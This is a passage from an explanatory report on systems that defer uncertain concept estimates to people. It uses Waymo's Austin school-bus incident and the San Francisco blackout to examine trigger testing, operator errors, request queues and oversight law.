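The accuracies in the table are for a single concept. When a decision depends on several concepts, the developer should also measure team accuracy on the decision itself. It makes sense to report separately the concept errors that would have changed the action, since a trigger can flag many harmless errors and miss the few dangerous ones.

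Developers should also check that the act of correcting concepts does not itself make the model less accurate. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this on their robot images by feeding each model its own concept predictions as if a person had supplied them. No concept value changed, so accuracy should have stayed the same. It did in a plain bottleneck, but it fell by 16.4 per cent in a concept embedding model and by 15.3 per cent in a probabilistic one. In models like these two, a person who only confirms the detector's estimates can make the decision worse.

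When a system acts step by step, a developer can answer only some of these questions from recorded data. They can replay a recorded drive and count the wrong estimates that would have prompted a question. But a correct answer from a person would have changed the car's next action and what its cameras recorded afterwards, so the developer has to measure team accuracy in live runs with real people and realistic delays. In the tag game, for example, correcting some concepts changed the error rate of another.

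### How many errors a test needs

Suppose a trigger misses a share *m* of all concept errors. If the errors are independent, the chance that it catches *n* of them in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. With *m* at 1 per cent and *n* at 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent. A trigger that misses 1 per cent of errors or more would therefore catch all 300 less than 5 per cent of the time, so if a trigger does catch them all, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that its miss rate is below 1 per cent. More generally, when a trigger misses none of *n* errors, the 95 per cent upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/*n*.

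A developer can measure missed errors only on cases in which the detector was wrong, so the test needs to include enough of those errors. The last column of the table shows how many cases the developer would have to label to find enough errors if 5 per cent of estimates are wrong.

| Miss rate to rule out | Errors needed if none is missed | Errors needed if one is missed | Cases to label if none is missed |
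|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 580 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 1,180 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 5,980 |

Small samples can look more convincing than they are. In *CALVIN-MAX* (2026), which tests how robot policies cope with changes in the middle of a task, people checked whether the changed tasks were still possible. They found no impossible case among the 26 in which the robot lost its grip on an object, but the 95 per cent interval for the share of possible tasks reached down to 87.1 per cent. The lower limit was 95.4 per cent for another kind of change, with 80 cases, and 99.0 per cent for all the changes together, with about 400. These intervals allow for error in both directions, so they require somewhat more cases than the table above.

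The strictest test will also reject many good triggers. A trigger with a true miss rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of catching 300 errors in a row. A developer who expects an occasional miss should plan a larger test that allows some misses, with its size decided beforehand. Adjusting the threshold after a failure and testing again on the same cases invalidates the result. Even with fresh cases each time, a trigger with a miss rate of exactly 1 per cent has about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

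The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but errors in successive video frames rarely are. The developer should therefore count separate buses, patients or runs instead of frames, and spread them over different days and places.

Finally, the limit applies only to conditions like those in the test. De Fauw and colleagues' system had very different error rates on two unfamiliar scanners, and Dolgov's regions covered more than twice as many errors in one kind of light as in the other. A developer who expects several kinds of change needs enough errors from each to test it separately. The developer also needs random audits after deployment to look for unexpected changes.

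## What happens when people are asked: evidence from driverless cars

Most of the human answers in the experiments described so far were simulated. Driverless taxis on public roads send questions about specific facts to real people, and two incidents show what can go wrong after a car sends a question. In Austin, Texas, a remote operator gave a wrong answer. In San Francisco, answers came late because too many cars sent requests at once.

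### A wrong answer in Austin

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and recommends safety measures, but does not regulate. It is examining several incidents in which driverless taxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, passed stopped school buses in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this sequence for the morning of 12 January 2026:

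1. A school bus stops to pick up pupils on an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. Its red lights flash and both its stop arms extend.
2. A Waymo car with nobody in it, coming the other way, is the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
3. Three other vehicles pass the bus in the lane beside it.
4. The Waymo car sends a remote operator the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
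5. A fourth vehicle overtakes the Waymo car and passes the bus.
6. The operator, in Novi, Michigan, answers "No".
7. The Waymo car drives past the bus while the stop arms are still out, and the vehicle behind it follows.

There was no crash. The car asked a person in daylight and clear weather, while it was stopped and had time to wait. The failure was the person's wrong answer, which changed what the car did. Because the car had already stopped, asking led to a worse result than waiting would have.

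The NTSB has not explained the answer. Its account from 3 March is preliminary, and in September the board still listed the cause as under investigation. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the board has added an incident from 25 March to the same inquiry. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months. He also lists questions that other companies could consider in the meantime.

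The question itself may be a weakness because it combines two concepts. "No" could mean that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its signals are off. Two separate questions would have shown which fact the operator had got wrong, and the car could have compared each answer with its own estimate.

The way the car used the answer matters too. Suppose, with invented figures, that the car gave active signals a probability of 70 per cent and that operators answer this question correctly 95 per cent of the time. After a "no", the probability is still

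0.7 × 0.05 / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 11 per cent.

If passing a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should pass only when the probability that the bus is loading is below about 1 per cent. A single operator would have to be right about 99.6 per cent of the time for their "no" to justify passing. A "no" from a second operator would lower the probability to 0.6 per cent, provided the two operators' mistakes were unrelated.

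### Other school-bus incidents had a different cause

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Waymo traced a series of the Austin incidents to its software, so wrong answers from operators do not explain all of them. The cars had stopped or were stopping for a bus when the software determined that they might be blocking it or another priority vehicle, and they moved off to get out of the way. This began with an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predict other road users' actions. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations.

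The filing does not mention remote assistance. A car with this fault could estimate "stop arm extended" correctly and still drive on because another goal outweighed stopping, so no uncertainty signal about the bus would have caught the error.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, but the incidents continued. The regulator opened another inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after the update, and that schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). The regulator has not yet established what caused the later incidents, so it is unclear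 how many involved an operator's answer.

### What nobody has published about the trigger

The public record does not show how Waymo's cars compute their uncertainty, whether anyone has calibrated it, or what threshold prompts a request. None of the seven companies that answered a 2026 Senate inquiry explained this. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, mentions only "triggers sent by a truck in certain scenarios".

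A request for help does not prove that the car was uncertain. Waymo told the same inquiry in a letter that its cars ask for help in ambiguous situations "even if the ADS [automated driving system] can confidently proceed". The car in Austin may have asked because its confidence was low, or because a fixed rule makes it check every stopped bus. The right remedy depends on which it was. If the car was nearly sure that the signals were on, it should have given the operator's "no" less weight.

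The two incidents are thus evidence about what happens between the request to a human and the action, but little evidence about whether the uncertainty signal picks out the right cases.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across a wide area. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but a car may first send a request for a person to confirm that it should go.

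According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. The blackout also caused a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests, and the backlog delayed answers. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller.

According to The Voice of San Francisco's report on a March 2026 city hearing, cars mostly crossed the dark junctions without trouble early in the blackout. As it continued into the evening, more of them requested confirmation, and the requests increasingly overloaded the operators. Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, and a spokesperson said just over 800 of its cars had entered it, which works out to about two stoppages per car. Each stoppage lasted at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco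 leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

The delays affected people who had nothing to do with the taxis. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that stalled cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Waiting in a traffic lane for an answer is therefore not always a safe fallback, even if it is safe for the car itself.

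Waymo has not published how many confirmation requests the cars sent, how long they waited for answers or how often the operators' answers changed what a car did. At the hearing, its representatives also declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic. Without these figures, we cannot tell how many of the requests were worth making. The 7,000 successful crossings suggest that the cars could often manage a dark junction, but Waymo does not say how many of those crossings involved an operator.

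### When every car asks at once

A company can usually run a large fleet with few operators because cars run into trouble at different times. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or about one for every 43 cars. This arrangement breaks down when the same distribution shift affects many cars at once and they all request help together. Each request may be reasonable, and a well-calibrated detector would not reduce the surge if the uncertainty were real.

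Suppose a large fleet has 30 operators who each take 20 seconds to answer a request, so together they clear 90 requests a minute. If a blackout raises requests to 400 a minute, the queue grows by 310 a minute and reaches 3,100 after ten minutes. A car that joins the queue then waits about 34 minutes (3,100 / 90).

The queue also remains after the surge ends. If requests then fall to 60 a minute, the operators can clear only 30 of the waiting requests a minute and need another 103 minutes to catch up.

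In a smaller fleet, the number of cars limits the queue, because a car that is already waiting would not send a second request. With 800 cars, the wait could not exceed about nine minutes, but the queue would stop growing only because nearly every car was standing still.

Operators can be overloaded even if the number of requests stays the same. Waymo told the Senate inquiry in a letter that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an operator answers. Suppose a fleet sends 300 requests a minute and the cars resolve 80 per cent of them, which leaves 60 for the operators. If unfamiliar conditions cut that share to 60 per cent, the operators have 120 to answer and the queue starts to grow. A company that bases its staffing on ordinary days may not notice how much it depends on cars resolving their own requests.

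### Four ways to reduce the queue

*Pooling identical questions* saves the most work if many cars send the same question. Suppose the 400 requests a minute come from 100 junctions where the traffic lights are out. If an operator confirms each outage once every five minutes and all nearby cars use the answer, the operators have only 20 questions a minute to answer. But a mistake reaches about 20 cars instead of one. The operators could check each pooled answer twice and still have time to spare. Pooling does not work for questions whose answers change within seconds, such as whether a pedestrian is about to cross.

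*Ranking by risk* gets the most dangerous cases answered first, such as a car blocking a fire engine, but does not shorten the queue. If 40 of the 400 requests a minute are urgent and operators take those first, they have time each minute for only 50 of the other 360. After ten minutes, 3,100 requests are still waiting, and the wait for a non-urgent answer is 62 minutes, compared with 34 without ranking.

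In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some of the stalled taxis were blocking other Waymo taxis, so operators may need to free certain cars before others can move. A queue that treats each car separately doesn't account for this. Smith also speculates that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests may have made the delays worse than a staff shortage alone would have. Waymo has since told the city that it has created a triage system.

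*More local context* prevents requests from arising. Waymo's main response was a software update that gives its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This is sensible if the doubt was about why the signal was dark, because a known power cut explains it. In the invented example, context would have to prevent at least 310 of the 400 requests a minute to stop the queue from growing. The danger is that fewer requests also mean fewer human checks in unusual conditions, when the cars' estimates are least well tested. Random audits of crossings made without a request would show how often this leads to mistakes.

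*Stopping service* limits the number of cars that can get stuck. Waymo eventually paused its service and told its cars to pull over, then returned them to its depots in waves. Koopman told Fortune that Waymo should have paused service as soon as the cars began having problems, and called the incident an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo said at the hearing that it had waited because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because the utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

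An automatic rule would avoid some of that delay. If the fleet in the example stopped accepting trips once the expected wait passed two minutes, it would stop when 180 requests were waiting, about 35 seconds into the surge. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told the Senate inquiry that it monitors how busy its operators are and, if necessary, reduces the number of available taxis, adds staff or moves requests to another centre. Cars already carrying passengers would still need answers, so this remedy works best alongside the others.

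### What the companies disclosed

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent seven companies 14 questions about their remote operators. His staff published the findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Every company refused to disclose how often its operators intervene. The table gives the reported one-way signal delays between a car and an operator. A dash means the findings contain no figure.

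| Company | Typical delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, operators in the US | 150 | – |
| Waymo, operators in the Philippines | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 to the operator, 80 to the car | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | – | – |

These delays matter most when a person steers the car directly, which the companies do not normally allow. Tesla permits it at up to 10 mph as a last resort. For a question about a concept, a quarter-second transmission delay matters little if the operator takes 20 seconds to answer. In San Francisco, the queue added minutes. To judge whether answers arrive in time, a regulator would need the total time from request to answer, including the slowest cases, but Waymo describes its average only as "a matter of seconds".

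Markey's staff ask whether a slow connection gave the Austin operator outdated information. That seems unlikely at the typical delay for US operators, because the car had already stopped for the bus and the stop arms were still out when the car started moving again. It is still possible if the connection was much slower than usual or the operator saw only a brief or partial view.

The companies withheld their intervention rates, and most treated the figures as confidential. May Mobility added that there is no standard way of counting, so comparisons could mislead. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its cars' performance, because the cars resolve most requests themselves, and reported that requests per mile have fallen over time. Both arguments have some merit, since a company that lowers its threshold for asking will record more requests and may become safer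 by doing so. But the companies could meet these objections by publishing the share of requests that an operator answered, the share of answers that changed the car's plan and the share that later proved wrong.

Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6 per cent now, a drop it attributes to better avoidance software. These are shares, so they do not show whether the total number of interactions has fallen.

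The companies also described their safeguards. Waymo's operators must pass a certification test for each type of request. If they make a mistake, they immediately lose the certification until they have retrained. An outside firm audited Waymo's programme in 2025. Aurora requires that its trucks remain safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the motorway. May Mobility's operators take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. Several companies measure their operators' performance, and Waymo measures correctness and handling time. Measuring handling time keeps the queue short, but it could encourage an operator to answer "no" after a glance when a longer look would have shown the signals.

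All seven companies maintained that their cars can reject bad advice. Markey's staff think the Austin incident casts doubt on this. The claim is more plausible when the advice conflicts with something the car is sure about. If an operator suggests a path and a cyclist enters it, the car can detect the cyclist and refuse. But if the car asks whether a bus's signals are on because it cannot tell, it has little basis for rejecting the answer. The same is true of any concept the car defers on because it is unsure.

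### How the request changes the answer

People may also answer differently when they know that a model has passed them the case, as two experiments found. Developers often estimate a deferring system's accuracy from answers that people gave while working alone, which assumes that this knowledge would not change their answers.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) had people and a model decide whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Individual people classified 96.1 per cent of the photographs correctly, and the model 97.2 per cent. The system deferred to a person when the model's score fell within a middle range, which the researchers set so that this happened for about 1 per cent of photographs.

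Each participant then judged 80 deferred photographs, 20 under each of four conditions: no message, a message that the model had deferred, the model's guess, or both the message and the guess. People were significantly more accurate when they learned that the model had deferred but did not see its guess. The message may have prompted them to look harder.

The choice of photographs partly explains why hiding the guess helped. Bondi and colleagues balanced the set so that the model was right on half of the pictures, which made its guess no more accurate than a coin flip. The same would be true of a calibrated detector that defers only when its probability is close to 50 per cent. With a wider deferral range, such as 8 to 92 per cent, the detector's estimate can contain useful information. The system can still keep the person's judgement independent by hiding the estimate and combining it with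 the person's answer afterwards.

A newer experiment comes closer to deferral on concepts, because the model showed some of its predictions about a case and withheld others. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, recruited 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The condition's three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Each has its own standard treatment, and a patient may have any combination of them.

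Each clinician first assessed three patients alone, then six with a model's help. One group saw all the model's predictions. For the other group, the researchers replaced the wrong predictions, and a few right ones, with the message "the model defers to you". In conditions where the model was likely to mislead, clinicians chose the right treatment 62 per cent of the time alone and 50 per cent when they saw its predictions. Withholding the predictions reversed part of this decline.

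But it also changed the kind of mistake clinicians made. When the model deferred, they left more patients who needed treatment untreated than when they worked alone. The effect was strongest among those who had not used AI in their practice before. Some may have taken the deferral to mean that the condition was absent, although everyone in this group had confirmed beforehand that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

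The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the difference between working with and without AI. The researchers also used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, which no real system could do. Even so, the result suggests that if the skin clinic's system shows confident predictions for four concepts and asks about a fifth, a dermatologist may take the missing prediction as weak evidence that the fifth concept is absent. The clinic should measure missed and false findings separately, with the actual request on the screen.

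Driverless-car companies already word their requests to operators differently. Motional's cars propose a plan for the operator to approve or change, and May Mobility's operators also approve the vehicle's proposals. The question in Austin was about a fact and proposed no action. Bondi and colleagues' result suggests that showing a proposal may make people more likely to accept a bad one. Neither experiment tested remote operators, who watch moving traffic and answer within seconds, so a company would have to run its own comparison. It could replay recorded scenes with known answers, vary the wording and include "I can't tell" as an option.

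### Legal duties of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

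The Act sets no general limit on how long a system may wait for a person or how often the person may be wrong. In one setting, the remote identification of people from biometric data such as their faces, it normally requires at least two qualified people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment taking effect that month had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Act's oversight requirements do not directly bind driverless cars, which come under separate EU rules for approving vehicles, but the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

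Senator Edward J. Markey's staff found no federal standards for remote assistance in the United States, and his office has announced a bill that would set standards for operators' location and qualifications, the delay between car and operator, and reporting. California has a response-time rule for calls from people, but not for requests from cars. At the San Francisco hearing, city supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the nearly hour-long wait on Waymo's emergency hotline with the 30 seconds that state law allows.
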